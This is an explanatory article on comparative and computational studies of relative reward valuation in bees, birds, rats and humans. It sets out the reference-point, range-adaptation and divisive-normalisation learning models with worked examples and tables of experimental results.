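The sixth experiment came closer to natural foraging. An opaque wall divided the arena, with the 45% and 30% flowers on one side and another pair, at 30% and 20%, on the other. The 20 bees could fly round the wall but never saw both pairs at once. When the researchers removed the wall and offered all four colours, the bees strongly preferred the 45% flower. Bees that move between patches within minutes can apparently rank all the flowers together, so they would be less likely to make the mistake in the wild.

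### How alike are the species?

The experiments differ too much to rank the species by the strength of their bias. Starlings and bumblebees got food every time, but with different delays or sugar concentrations, while rats and people got identical rewards with different probabilities. A delay of 14 seconds instead of 10 can't be put on the same scale as sugar water at half the strength. The figures for people also come from first trials, while those for rats come from the first session. It is easier to compare which option each species preferred.

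| Learner | B and C paid the same | A and C had the same rank, but A paid more | B paid more than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | C, about 80% | C or A, depending on the experiment | – |
| Starlings | C, 70% | A, 80% | no preference |
| Rats | C, 64–70% | no preference | C, 67% |
| People, free choice | C, 70–83% | A, 53–64% | C, 73% |
| People, forced sampling | C, 60–76% | A, 64–69% | no preference |
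| Bumblebees | C, slightly | no preference | C, slightly |

Starlings provide the best evidence that animals retain absolute information, because both their choices and the timing of their pecks reflected the true delays. People and rats also retained some, as their choices between options of equal rank show. Solvi and colleagues suggest that bumblebees differ from starlings and people in this respect, perhaps because bees live almost entirely on nectar and pollen and have less need to compare very different foods. But the bees' equal-rank test was harder than the starlings', because the bees' A was only one and a half times as sweet as C, while the starlings' A was twice as fast as C.

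Bordeaux Neurocampus describes relative valuation as a feature that evolution has conserved in humans and rodents. The similar choices are consistent with that, but they could also come from different processes. Under Gibbon's rule, a pigeon that only decides when to leave a key prefers C, and Solvi and colleagues' bees could show the same preference by remembering which flower of a pair was better. Neither process needs a stored value that depends on the average reward of a context.

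## Does hunger or effort during learning have the same effect?

Hunger has the same effect. Starlings, pigeons, fish and locusts prefer food they learned about when hungry to equally good food they learned about when well fed. Effort has a similar effect in starlings, but researchers disagree about whether it does in pigeons.

### Why equal rewards can have unequal values

The usual explanation is state-dependent valuation. A hungry animal benefits more from the same amount of food than a well-fed one, and it learns to value a food source according to that benefit. Kacelnik and colleagues trace part of the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. They add that if animals learn values from experience, their state during learning should affect their later choices, even after that state has changed.

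An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that an animal's well-being grows with the square root of its energy reserves, so that each extra unit of energy helps a little less than the one before. Two food sources each provide 5 units, but the animal learns about one when hungry and the other after a meal:

| State during learning | Reserves before and after eating | Well-being before and after | Benefit |
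|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 4 → 9 | 2.00 → 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Fed beforehand | 20 → 25 | 4.47 → 5.00 | 0.53 |

If the delta rule uses this benefit as the reward, the estimates settle at 1.00 and 0.53. With β = 5, an animal offered both sources then picks the "hungry" one 91% of the time, even though its hunger is now the same for both and either would benefit it equally. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes similar simulations, in which the prediction error depends on the learner's state. Like real animals, the simulated animals preferred the option they had learned about while deprived of food.

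### Starlings that accepted a longer wait

In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, twelve wild-caught starlings encountered two keys in separate sessions. They preferred the key that had fed them when they were hungrier. Each bird had received the same number of rewards from both keys before choosing between them, so the preference can't have come from extra practice or a larger total of rewards.

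The birds lost nothing by that preference, because the food was the same. Pompilio and Kacelnik tested whether starlings would still favour the "hungry" option if it made them wait longer. The option they learned about after eating always delivered food in 10 seconds. The "hungry" option took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. When both took 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the "hungry" one. The preference weakened as the extra wait grew and disappeared at 17.5 seconds.

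So the delay had to be 75% longer to cancel the effect of hunger. If starlings value an option by its benefit per second of waiting, which is only a rough guide, the food had been worth about 1.75 times as much to the hungry birds. In the starling context experiment, a delay only 40% longer was enough to cancel the advantage of having been the better option. Hunger may not generally be the stronger influence, though, because its effect presumably depends on how hungry the birds are.

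The birds remembered the delays correctly, and their hunger during the test did not affect their preference. This is hard to explain if they worked out how much each option would benefit them when choosing. If they had, they should have chosen the shorter delay whenever the delays differed and had no preference when they were equal.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in animals only distantly related to birds. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes an experiment, published in 2006, with desert locusts, a type of grasshopper. The locusts preferred food they had eaten when low on energy to food they had eaten when sated, whether or not they were hungry during the test. In an experiment published in 2009, banded tetras, a small freshwater fish, also preferred signals they had learned about when hungrier.

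### Does harder work make a reward more valuable?

Work uses energy, so it could raise the value of a reward in the same way as hunger. An animal that starts with 9 units and spends 5 reaching its food has 4 left. On the invented curve, eating then takes it back to 9, a benefit of 1.00. An animal that spends nothing goes from 9 to 14, a benefit of only 0.74.

In the best-known experiment on effort, eight pigeons started each trial by pecking a white circle either once or 20 times (Clement, Feltus and colleagues, 2000, *"Work ethic" in pigeons*). Two colours then appeared, and if the bird pecked the correct one, it received food six seconds later. One pair of colours always followed a single peck, and a different pair always followed 20.

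In 69% of test choices between the two correct colours, the pigeons picked the one that had followed 20 pecks. They did the same in 84% of choices between the two incorrect colours, which had never led to food in training. The number of pecks required at the start of the test trial (none, one or 20) made no significant difference, so the birds were not just using the number of pecks as a cue to which colour to choose.

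"Work ethic" is a misleading name for this preference. As Kacelnik and colleagues point out, the animals choose to get, without working, a reward that used to require more work, rather than choosing to work harder.

Clement and colleagues attributed the result to contrast. Twenty pecks leave a pigeon in a worse state than one peck does, so the colour that signals food brings a bigger improvement after 20 pecks. They thought the incorrect colour then gained value from the correct one beside it, through the value transfer that Zentall's group had proposed earlier. They also considered another explanation, that hard work makes pigeons more alert. If so, the pigeons should have learned the colours faster and pecked the correct colour more quickly after 20 pecks, but neither difference was reliable.

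Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007) repeatedly failed to reproduce the preference, and Zentall and Singer replied that the birds had not had enough training. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli tested this explanation in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons* (2009). They gave pigeons at least 60 further sessions after the birds had learned the task, compared with 20 in the original study. The birds still showed no significant preference for the signals that followed harder work, either in the original procedure or in one modelled on the starling experiments.

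*Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort* provides some positive evidence from a different arrangement. Birds that initially favoured one of two feeders favoured it less after it required one peck and the other required 30. No similar shift appeared when the food from each feeder no longer depended on how much work the birds had done. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a later review of pigeon cognition, still lists a preference for harder-won rewards among the birds' biases. But the original result came from eight birds and the replications failed even after longer training, so 20 pecks at a key do not seem to change a pigeon's preferences reliably.

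The evidence from starlings is stronger, perhaps because their work was more tiring. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which the birds made either four or 16 one-metre flights for the same reward. They later preferred the signal that had followed 16 flights.

Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2011), in *How costs affect preferences*, used starlings to compare contrast with state-dependent valuation. The two explanations lead to the same prediction about tiring work but can lead to different ones about waiting. Under contrast, any unpleasant experience makes the next reward more welcome, so a long wait should raise an option's value. Under state-dependent valuation, energy is what matters, so a wait should have little effect because sitting still uses little of it.

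In two experiments, the birds learned about options that followed longer or shorter waits, and in a third they learned about options that followed different numbers of flights. They then chose between the options without having to wait or fly. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on their choices, but the birds preferred options that had required more flying. Their choices among three levels of flying also fitted a single scale of value, because their preference for the option with the most flights over the one with the fewest was at least as strong as their preference between either of those and the middle option.

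This favours the energy explanation, but the experiments do not rule out contrast completely, because the birds may have found the flights more unpleasant than the waits. Aw and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why experiments on contrast have been unreliable. If so, one likely reason is that a pigeon uses much less energy pecking a key than a starling uses making repeated flights.

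### A race between values learned earlier

The race between response times that Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated comes from the Sequential Choice Model, which Kacelnik's group developed. The group argues that foraging animals usually come across one food item at a time, so they have had little need to evolve a separate way of choosing between items that appear together.

The model makes a surprising prediction about speed. Suppose that, on its own, B gets a response after 2, 4 or 6 seconds, equally often, and C after 1, 3 or 5. If each option draws one of its times at random, there are nine equally likely races:

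| Option | Wins | Average time alone | Average time when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 of 9 | 4.0 s | 2.7 s |
| C | 6 of 9 | 3.0 s | 2.3 s |

The animal therefore responds faster when it has a choice than when only one option is available, because slow responses tend to lose the race and are never observed. The effect is larger for the less popular option, which wins only when its own response is unusually quick. If the animal instead compared the options before choosing, it should take longer to respond when it has a choice.

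Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. The birds' typical response times did not differ between one option and two. The researchers also analysed the full spread of response times, where the model predicted a reliable speed-up only for B. B showed the largest speed-up, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). No option showed the slowdown that deliberation would cause.

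The test was unlikely to detect a speed-up for A or C because the starlings were probably already pecking them almost as fast as they could, typically within 0.57 and 0.65 seconds when each appeared alone. That may also be why the model underestimated their preference for A over C. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that the birds must choose in some other way when response times are this short and similar.

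A later experiment gave the birds more room to speed up. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, trained starlings on six options that delivered one to four food pellets after 5 to 20 seconds. When an option appeared alone, the nine birds in the analysis responded faster if it was one they chose more often in pairs. On average, they responded to each option at least as fast in choices as when it appeared alone. The difference was greatest for the options they liked least, and was about 25 seconds for one of the poorest, a single pellet after 10 seconds.

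Of the studies that Kacelnik and colleagues review, four found shorter response times in choices, two found no clear change, and none found longer ones. This is good evidence against slow deliberation, but a comparison that took only a few hundredths of a second could easily go unnoticed. Kacelnik and colleagues knew of no study that had directly run the same test in people, who may well reason about their options when they read descriptions of them.

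The model does not explain why one option becomes worth more than another. A starling might respond quickly to C because it was hungry when it learned about C or because C was better than D, and the race would work the same way in either case.

### Telling hunger apart from comparison

The effects of hunger and comparison are easy to confuse, because an animal in a context with better options is also better fed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) showed how this can mislead researchers in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. Their starlings chose between an option that gave more food and one that gave food sooner. During training, the birds also met a third, poorer option in two versions, one of which provided more food per session than the other.

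The birds tended to favour the larger meal more strongly when the third option was the less nourishing version (p = 0.06), possibly because they judged the two main options by comparison with the third. But Schuck-Paim and colleagues produced a clearer change in preference without a third option, by varying how much extra food the birds received (p = 0.008). When the researchers brought back the third option and used extra food to equalise what the birds ate, they found no difference between its two versions (p = 0.68). Only six birds took part in that test, so it could have missed a small effect of comparison. Hunger probably acted here at the moment of choice, by changing how much the birds cared about a larger meal, rather than through what they had learned earlier.

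Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem in their context experiment by lengthening every fifth pause between ordinary trials, which made up for the shorter waits in the rich context. The birds still preferred C.

Hunger therefore does not explain the preference for C, and comparison with other options does not explain the preference for "hungry" food. In the hunger experiments, each option appeared alone in its own sessions, so it was exactly average for its context. The two kinds of experiment separate the explanations:

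| What differed during learning | Hunger predicts | Comparison predicts | Starlings preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, with each option met alone | the "hungry" option | neither | the "hungry" option |
| The other option in the context, with food arriving at the same rate | neither | C | C |

Hunger is even less likely to explain the results in people, who earned points or small sums of money rather than food.

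Kacelnik and colleagues think both effects arise during learning, when a reward makes a stronger impression if the animal is in greater need or if the reward is better than the others around it. An experiment could compare the two influences by keeping starlings hungry while they learn about A and B, and feeding them before they learn about C and D. If B and C had equal delays, hunger would favour B and rank would favour C.

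## Can measuring outcomes against an average explain the preference?

Measuring outcomes against an average explains the preference for C over B well, but not all the other choices people and animals make. A learner that subtracts its context's average from every outcome learns to value C more than B. But if it subtracts the whole average, it also learns to value A and C equally, whereas people and starlings usually prefer A. A learner that subtracts most of the average comes closer to what people do.

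### Keeping an average for each context

The reference-point model adds one quantity to the delta rule. Besides an estimate Q for each option, the learner keeps a running average V for each context. With full feedback, it makes three updates after every choice:

Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₁(r_chosen − V − Q_chosen)

Q_unchosen ← Q_unchosen + α₂(r_unchosen − V − Q_unchosen)

V ← V + α₃[(r_chosen + r_unchosen)/2 − V]

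The first two lines are the ordinary delta rule with r − V in place of r, so the learner values each outcome by how far it lies above or below the context's average. The third line uses the delta rule to learn that average. If V starts at zero and α₃ is zero, V stays at zero and the learner stores absolute values.

In the example where A, B, C and D pay on 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of trials, the averages settle at 0.75 and 0.25, so B ends at −0.15 and C at +0.15. It takes a while to get there. If all three learning rates are 0.1 and everything starts at zero, the quantities develop like this on average:

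| Trials with each pair | V, rich | V, poor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

At first the learner slightly favours B, because it has hardly begun to subtract anything. After about ten trials it favours B and C equally. After 30, a learner with β = 5 picks C 75% of the time. So the model predicts that the mistake grows with learning.

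With partial feedback, the learner's own estimate stands in for the missing outcome of the unchosen option:

V ← V + α₃[(r_chosen + Q_unchosen)/2 − V]

With partial feedback, the model updates Q only for the chosen option. Q_unchosen already has the average subtracted, so it keeps V too close to zero. If the learner keeps sampling both options, V settles at two thirds of the true average, which is 0.50 in the rich context and 0.17 in the poor one. Q ends at 0.10 for B and 0.23 for C. C is still valued more than B, but the gap is less than half as large as with full feedback.

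### Learning to avoid losses

Palminteri and colleagues originally developed the model to explain why people learn to avoid losses about as well as they learn to seek gains, even though successful avoidance brings no reward.

An absolute learner has more trouble learning from losses than from gains. Suppose that one symbol loses 50 cents on 25% of trials and another loses 50 cents on 75%, and that both estimates start at zero. If the learner sticks to the safer symbol, its estimate for that symbol falls towards −12.5 cents, below the untried symbol's estimate of zero. The learner has to try the worse symbol to find out how bad it is, and once it starts avoiding that symbol, it learns nothing more about it. Gains don't cause this problem, because the estimate for a symbol that wins 50 cents on 75% of trials climbs towards 37.5 cents, well above the estimate for the other symbol.

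Subtracting the average removes most of this difference. The two losing symbols average −25 cents, so losing nothing counts as 25 cents better than average and reinforces the choice that led to it.

The experiment tested 28 people in a brain scanner. Each of four sessions had four new pairs of symbols, with 24 trials per pair. In two pairs people could win 50 cents or get nothing, and in the other two they could lose 50 cents or get nothing. The better symbol of each pair gave the better outcome on 75% of trials and the worse symbol on 25%. One gain pair and one loss pair came with full feedback, the others with partial. The table shows how often people picked the better symbol and how often the fitted models did:

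| Pair | People | Absolute model | Reference-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, partial feedback | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Losses, partial feedback | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| Gains, full feedback | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Losses, full feedback | 86% | 81% | 84% |

People did equally well with gains and losses, but the absolute model did slightly worse with losses. The reference-point model fitted better even after a penalty for its extra learning rate, although the models never differed by more than three percentage points here.

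They differed much more in the test that followed. Without warning or feedback, people had to choose between the last session's eight symbols in every possible pairing. The gain pair is the rich context here and the loss pair is the poor one. B, from the gain pair, won 50 cents a quarter of the time, and C, from the loss pair, lost 50 cents a quarter of the time.

| Choice | People | Absolute model | Reference-point model |
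|---|---|---|---|
| B over C, full feedback | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| B over C, partial feedback | 54% | 84% | 61% |
| A over C, full feedback | 77% | 97% | 71% |
| A over C, partial feedback | 80% | 96% | 91% |

After full feedback, people tended to choose a symbol that could only lose them money (C) over one that could only win it (B). They chose B in 36% of these pairings, but that figure is uncertain by itself, with a standard error of eight points. Across all the pairings in the test, people also chose C more often than B (61% versus 40%, p < 0.01).

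The researchers fitted the models to the learning trials alone, then used them to predict choices in the test. The reference-point model correctly predicted both the reversal after full feedback and its absence after partial feedback, because it had learned the averages less completely from partial feedback. By the end of learning, its averages for the gain and loss pairs were 34 cents apart with full feedback and 22 cents apart with partial feedback, compared with a true gap of 50 cents.

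The model was much worse at predicting individual choices. Its log-likelihood, which measures how probable people's choices were under the model, was −172 over the 112 test choices, compared with −220 for the absolute model. Random guessing would have scored −78, better than either model. One likely reason is that both models assumed people would choose as consistently in the test as they had while learning.

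People did not seem to reason their way to the reference point. Of the 17 participants the researchers interviewed afterwards, 88% knew that the symbols had come in fixed pairs, but only 35% correctly reported that gains and losses had been in separate pairs.

Palminteri and colleagues also tested models whose reference point averaged only the outcomes people received, or only the better outcome of each trial. These fitted less well and did not reproduce the reversal. The actor-critic model did better than these. In it, outcomes above the context's expected value strengthen the tendency to repeat a choice. Adding two versions of this model to the comparison reduced the estimated share of people best described by the reference-point model from 92% to 51%. The evidence therefore supports some kind of relative learning more strongly than it supports this exact formula.

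### Learning only the difference

Klein and colleagues used a simpler rule with no average at all. For each pair, the learner stores one number, d, the expected difference between the two outcomes:

d ← d + α[(r_A − r_B) − d]

A's relative value is d and B's is −d. In the 90/60/40/10 example, d settles at 0.3 in both contexts, which puts A and C at +0.3 and B and D at −0.3.

These are twice the values in the reference-point model, because an option is half as far from the average of its pair as it is from its partner. Halving β cancels this doubling, so the two learners choose identically once the averages have settled. Both predict that people would prefer C to the better-paying A in Klein's third experiment, because C was 25 percentage points above its context's average and A was only 5 above its own.

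The rules do differ during learning. Klein's learner favours C over B from the start, without an early phase of preferring B. It also requires information about both outcomes and has no obvious way to handle three or more options, whereas an average works for any number.

Klein and colleagues fitted the rules to people's learning choices and then used them to predict each person's first choice in every new pair. On average, the difference rule gave the options people chose a probability of 0.62 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. The absolute learner gave them 0.43 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The reference-point version also predicted these first choices poorly, although it had fitted the learning choices better than the difference rule, clearly in the first experiment (p = 0.002) and less clearly in the second (p = 0.09).

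Klein's team thought the likely cause was that the fitted model learned faster from chosen outcomes than from unchosen ones. The learned value of an option that is chosen often then moves most of the way to its final level, while that of a rarely chosen option moves less. This helps the model reproduce the choices of someone who keeps picking a favourite from a familiar pair, but it helps little when A is paired with C, because both were favourites in their original pairs.

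A slowly learned average could also make the model's predictions differ from people's choices. In Klein's first set of symbols, people showed no preference between A and C, although A paid 20 percentage points more often. If α₃ is 0.03 and the other learning rates are 0.1, the value the reference-point learner assigns to A is still 0.10 higher than C's after 30 trials with each pair. That is half of A's advantage in pay, so the learner should still choose A more often.

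This evidence against the reference-point model is limited, since it rests on four first choices from each of 54 people. Klein and colleagues declined to name a best model and expected the exact rule to vary with the task.

### One model for people and rats

The reference-point model described both people and rats better than an absolute-value model did in parallel experiments by Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues, according to INCIA, the Bordeaux research institute of study co-leader Shauna Parkes. The team's preprint, *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, also reports in its abstract some differences between the species in the model's fitted parameters.

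Besides β, the models had separate learning rates for the learning and transfer phases, a bias towards options on the left and a rate of forgetting. The researchers simulated learners with known parameter values and checked whether fitting the models recovered those values. For the transfer-phase learning rate, the true and recovered values correlated at 0.98 in simulated rats and 0.85 in simulated people. For the forgetting rate in simulated people, the correlation was only 0.51, so an apparent difference between the species in how fast they forget could easily be an artefact of the fitting.

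The choices themselves show more clearly where rats and people depart from the model. In all three sets of payoffs, A and C were equally far above their averages, and B and D were equally far below theirs, so a learner that had fully learned the averages should choose at random between A and C and between B and D. Rats chose at random between A and C in their first test session, but they preferred B to D in every set, choosing it 57% to 69% of the time. People tended to choose A over C in the first two sets, and B over D only in the third.

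An average that is still being learned cannot easily explain this pattern. If V is still too low in the rich context, it inflates the learned values of A and B by the same amount, so the learner should prefer A over C exactly as strongly as B over D. Neither species did that in the first two sets.

### How much of the average do learners subtract?

Response times suggest that learners keep some track of absolute rewards. If they stored only distances from the average, they should have treated the rich and poor pairs alike. In the experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people took longer to choose in loss pairs than in gain pairs, although they learned both equally well. Rats took 7–17% longer to choose between C and D than between A and B, although the difference in reward was the same within each pair. People in the parallel experiments showed no such slowing.

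A mixed model allows for this by giving relative value a weight w between 0 and 1 and absolute value the remaining 1 − w. In its simplest form, this comes to the same thing as subtracting only part of the average:

value = average pay of the option − w × average pay of the context

In the 90/60/40/10 example, B is worth 0.60 − 0.75w and C is worth 0.40 − 0.25w. C is worth more than B when w is above 0.4, and A is worth more than C when w is below 1. A learner with w between 0.4 and 1 therefore makes the mistake in the critical test but still prefers A to C. The reference-point model with partial feedback is a mixture of this kind, since it subtracts two thirds of the average.

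People's first choices in the human and rat study fit such a mixture quite well. The table compares them with a learner whose w is 0.8 and whose β is 4, values that suit these data:

| Payoffs of A, B, C, D | C over B: people, mixture | A over C: people, mixture | B over D: people, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 83%, 83% | 61%, 60% | 48%, 60% |
| 100%, 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 73%, 73% | 64%, 62% | 47%, 62% |
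| 87.5%, 50%, 50%, 12.5% | 70%, 77% | 53%, 57% | 62%, 57% |

The mixture fails mainly on the choice between B and D in the first two sets. People had seldom chosen either symbol while learning, so they may have attended less to the symbols' payoffs. The forced-sampling experiments support this, because people in them saw every symbol equally often and preferred B to D in the same two sets (73% and 77%). These people also seem to have subtracted less of the average. They were indifferent between B at 62.5% and C at 37.5%, which the mixture predicts when w is 0.4.

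A weight of 0.8 need not mean that each person subtracts 80% of the average. If four people in five subtracted all of it and the fifth subtracted none, then with β = 4 the group would choose C over B 71% of the time in the middle set and A over C 58% of the time, close to the rates if everyone subtracted 80%. Some people may subtract part of the average while others subtract all or none of it. When Palminteri and colleagues fitted their model to each person, 4 of the 28 had α₃ = 0, which makes them pure absolute learners.

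Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, estimate how each person weights two scores for every outcome. Their model combines the scores using that weight and uses the result in the delta rule. The absolute score is the outcome's position between the lowest and highest outcomes of the whole experiment, and the relative score is its position between the lowest and highest on that trial. When two options pay different amounts, the higher outcome always gets a relative score of 1 and the lower one 0, however close they are.

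In their second experiment, B paid 21 points on average and C paid 18. Suppose outcomes across the whole experiment range from 10 to 30. If B pays 21 and A beats it, B's absolute score is 0.55 and its relative score is 0. If C pays 18 and beats D, C's absolute score is 0.40 and its relative score is 1. If this happened on every trial, the learner would prefer C with any weight above 0.13 on the relative score. The simple mixture needed a weight of 0.4 in the earlier example, so a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the formula and payoffs.

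Researchers also cannot estimate the weight from learning trials alone. Hayes and Touchard's first experiment had no transfer test, so they set the weight to 0. They reached the same conclusions when they set it to 1.

### Rewards of different sizes

Subtraction works less well when rewards differ in size. In the experiments where a win brought 10 points in the rich context and 1 in the poor one, A is 2.5 points above its context's average and C only 0.25. The model correctly predicts that people will prefer C to B. But it also predicts a strong preference for A over C, and people in the 11-country study chose A only 56% of the time. It also wrongly predicts much better learning in the rich pairs, because subtracting the same amount from both options leaves the gap between them unchanged. In a task that varied both the size of outcomes and whether they were gains or losses, Bavard, Lebreton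 and colleagues found that the best model used a reference point and rescaled outcomes by their range.

A larger comparison is even less favourable to the reference point on its own. Hoxha and Palminteri (2025), in *Introducing the CORTEX database*, fitted three models to 2,534 people from 31 experiments. They used two standard scores that penalise models for extra parameters, AIC and the usually stricter BIC:

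| Best model | People, by AIC | People, by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Range adaptation | 1,254 | 916 |
| Absolute values | 1,094 | 1,481 |
| Reference point | 186 | 137 |

The absolute model does far better here than in the reanalysis of eight experiments, where it best described only about 8% of people. The two comparisons used different rival models and different tasks. Many of the choices also come from learning trials, where absolute and relative learners behave similarly, so the penalty for extra parameters can determine which model ranks best.

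The choice of experiments also puts the reference-point explanation at a disadvantage. More than half of the people in the database took part in the studies with 10-point and 1-point wins, where subtracting an average was bound to work poorly. The database does not include the experiments by Palminteri and colleagues or Klein and colleagues, in which every win or loss was the same size.

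## Do learners also rescale rewards, or reward themselves for picking the best?

Learners seem to partly rescale rewards when one context pays larger amounts than another. An internal reward for picking the best option explains most of the same choices about as well. But neither idea, in its usual form, explains why people prefer C when every reward is the same size.

### Two ways to rescale a reward

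Unlike subtracting an average, range adaptation changes the gaps between rewards. It replaces each outcome with its position between the worst and best outcomes of the context:

r′ = (r − min) / (max − min)

The worst outcome becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The learner then applies the delta rule to the rescaled outcome:

Q ← Q + α(r′ − Q)

Divisive normalisation, an idea from research on perception, uses the same update but divides each outcome by the total available in the context:

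r′ = r / (sum of outcomes in the context)

In the experiments with 10-point and 1-point wins, the outcomes ranged from 0 to 10 in the rich context and from 0 to 1 in the poor one. Range adaptation therefore turns both kinds of win into 1:

| Option | Payoff | True value | Value after range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points at 75% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 10 points at 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 point at 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
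| D | 1 point at 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This learner prefers C to B. It also learns both pairs equally well and is indifferent between A and C, two results that the reference-point model had trouble with. People in the 11-country study were also close to indifferent between A and C.

Divisive normalisation can give the same values. The two options in the rich context pay a combined average of 10 points, and those in the poor context pay 1 point. Dividing each outcome by its context's total again turns every win into 1. Experiments with pairs like these therefore can't show which of the two rules people use.

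To use the range rule, the learner must also know the minimum and maximum. In some versions, both start at zero and move as more extreme outcomes arrive. In others, the learner knows them from the start, or sets them on each trial from the outcomes on the screen. These versions can make different predictions, as later experiments show.

### Euros and cents, gains and losses

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues tested rescaling and centring together. Their 60 participants learned four pairs of symbols. With two of the pairs they could win money, 1 euro in one pair and 10 cents in the other, and with the other two they could lose the same amounts. The better symbol in each pair gave the better outcome on 75% of trials, and the worse symbol did so on 25%. Twenty participants had partial feedback throughout,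 and the other 40 had full feedback on half the trials.

People learned to avoid losses just as well as they learned to win. They picked the better symbol more often when a euro was at stake than when 10 cents were, by about 10 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second.

They then chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback or real money. The better small-gain symbol (C) had earned 7.5 cents per try on average, and people chose it 71% of the times it appeared. The worse large-gain symbol (B) had earned 25 cents, but people chose it only 41% of the time. They also chose the better small-loss symbol, which lost 2.5 cents on average, more often than the worse small-gain symbol, which earned 2.5 cents (56% against 42%). These rates cover all of a symbol's pairings, but the reversals also appeared when people chose directly between the two symbols.

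The model that best fitted these choices starts by turning every outcome into 0 or 1. It divides the outcome by the size of the stake, then adds 1 in loss contexts. Winning a euro, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss all become 1. The learner then mixes this relative outcome with the actual amount in euros:

r′ = w × relative outcome + (1 − w) × actual outcome

The weight w averaged 0.50. The values that such a learner would eventually reach are:

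| Symbol | Average pay | Fully relative (w = 1) | Half of each (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, better | +75 cents | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Large gains, worse (B) | +25 cents | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small gains, better (C) | +7.5 cents | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Small gains, worse | +2.5 cents | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Small losses, better | −2.5 cents | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Small losses, worse | −7.5 cents | 0.25 | 0.09 |
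| Large losses, better | −25 cents | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large losses, worse | −75 cents | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The half-and-half learner makes both mistakes that people made, but still values a euro more than 10 cents. The larger stakes helped people learn less than fully absolute learning predicted, but more than fully relative learning predicted.

Bavard and colleagues also tried two less drastic changes to an absolute learner. In the first, a euro was worth less than ten times as much as 10 cents, as economists often assume. This model predicted the learning choices as well as the mixture did, but could not explain why people would prefer a losing symbol to a winning one. The second stored absolute values and rescaled them only at the moment of choice. It cannot produce a reversal, because B and C are then rescaled together, which keeps B ahead.

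The weight on relative outcomes was higher in the group that had some full feedback (0.58) than in the group that had only partial feedback (0.34). Absolute values predicted people's choices better in the first half of a learning session, and relative values did in the second half, which makes sense because it takes time to find out what a context contains.

### Adding a third option

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, separated the range rule from the divisive rule by adding a third option to some contexts. An extra outcome between the worst and the best leaves the range unchanged but makes the sum larger. Their participants learned four contexts, 45 trials each, and saw the outcomes of all the options after every choice. Payoffs varied by a few points around the averages shown here:

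| Context | Average points | Range rule | Divisive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, two options | 50, 14 | 1, 0 | 0.78, 0.22 |
| Narrow, three options | 50, 32, 14 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 |
| Wide, two options | 86, 14 | 1, 0 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| Wide, three options | 86, 50, 14 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.09 |

Suppose someone later must choose between the 50-point option from the narrow pair and the 86-point option from the wide set of three. A learner of absolute values takes the 86-point option, and a range-adapting learner is indifferent. A learner that divides by the sum takes the 50-point option, because it values that option at 0.78 and the 86-point option at 0.57.

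In the transfer test, 150 people chose between the ten options in every possible pairing. They chose the best options from sets of three slightly more often than the best options from pairs (p < 0.0001), the opposite of what the divisive rule predicts. The range rule doesn't predict this difference either, since it gives all four of these best options a value of 1.

The range rule also failed to predict that people would choose the 86-point options more often than the 50-point options that had been the best in the narrow contexts, so absolute payoffs had some influence here. But people chose the 50-point option from the wide set of three less often than the best options from the narrow contexts, which also paid 50 points. This is expected if its middle rank had lowered its value.

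Bavard and Palminteri fitted each rule to the learning choices and used it to predict the 180 transfer choices. The average log-likelihood was −275 for absolute values, −143 for the divisive rule and −117 for the range rule. Random guessing would have scored −125, so only the range rule predicted the choices better than chance, and only slightly.

Its main fault was with the middle options. The rule places them exactly halfway between the worst and the best, yet people chose them hardly more often than the worst. Bavard and Palminteri therefore added an exponent, k:

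r′ = [(r − min) / (max − min)]ᵏ

The fitted exponents averaged 2.97, which turns a middle value of 0.5 into about 0.13. This raised the score to −98.

The curve may arise because the best outcome stands out and makes the others look alike. It may also arise because people give less weight to outcomes they did not choose, and they had chosen the middle options on only about 7% of trials. Forcing people to choose each option five times made no clear difference. In two further experiments with 200 people, Bavard and Palminteri made the best option unavailable, though still visible, on half or three quarters of the trials in some contexts. People then chose the middle option on 48% or 67% of trials and valued it far more in the transfer test.

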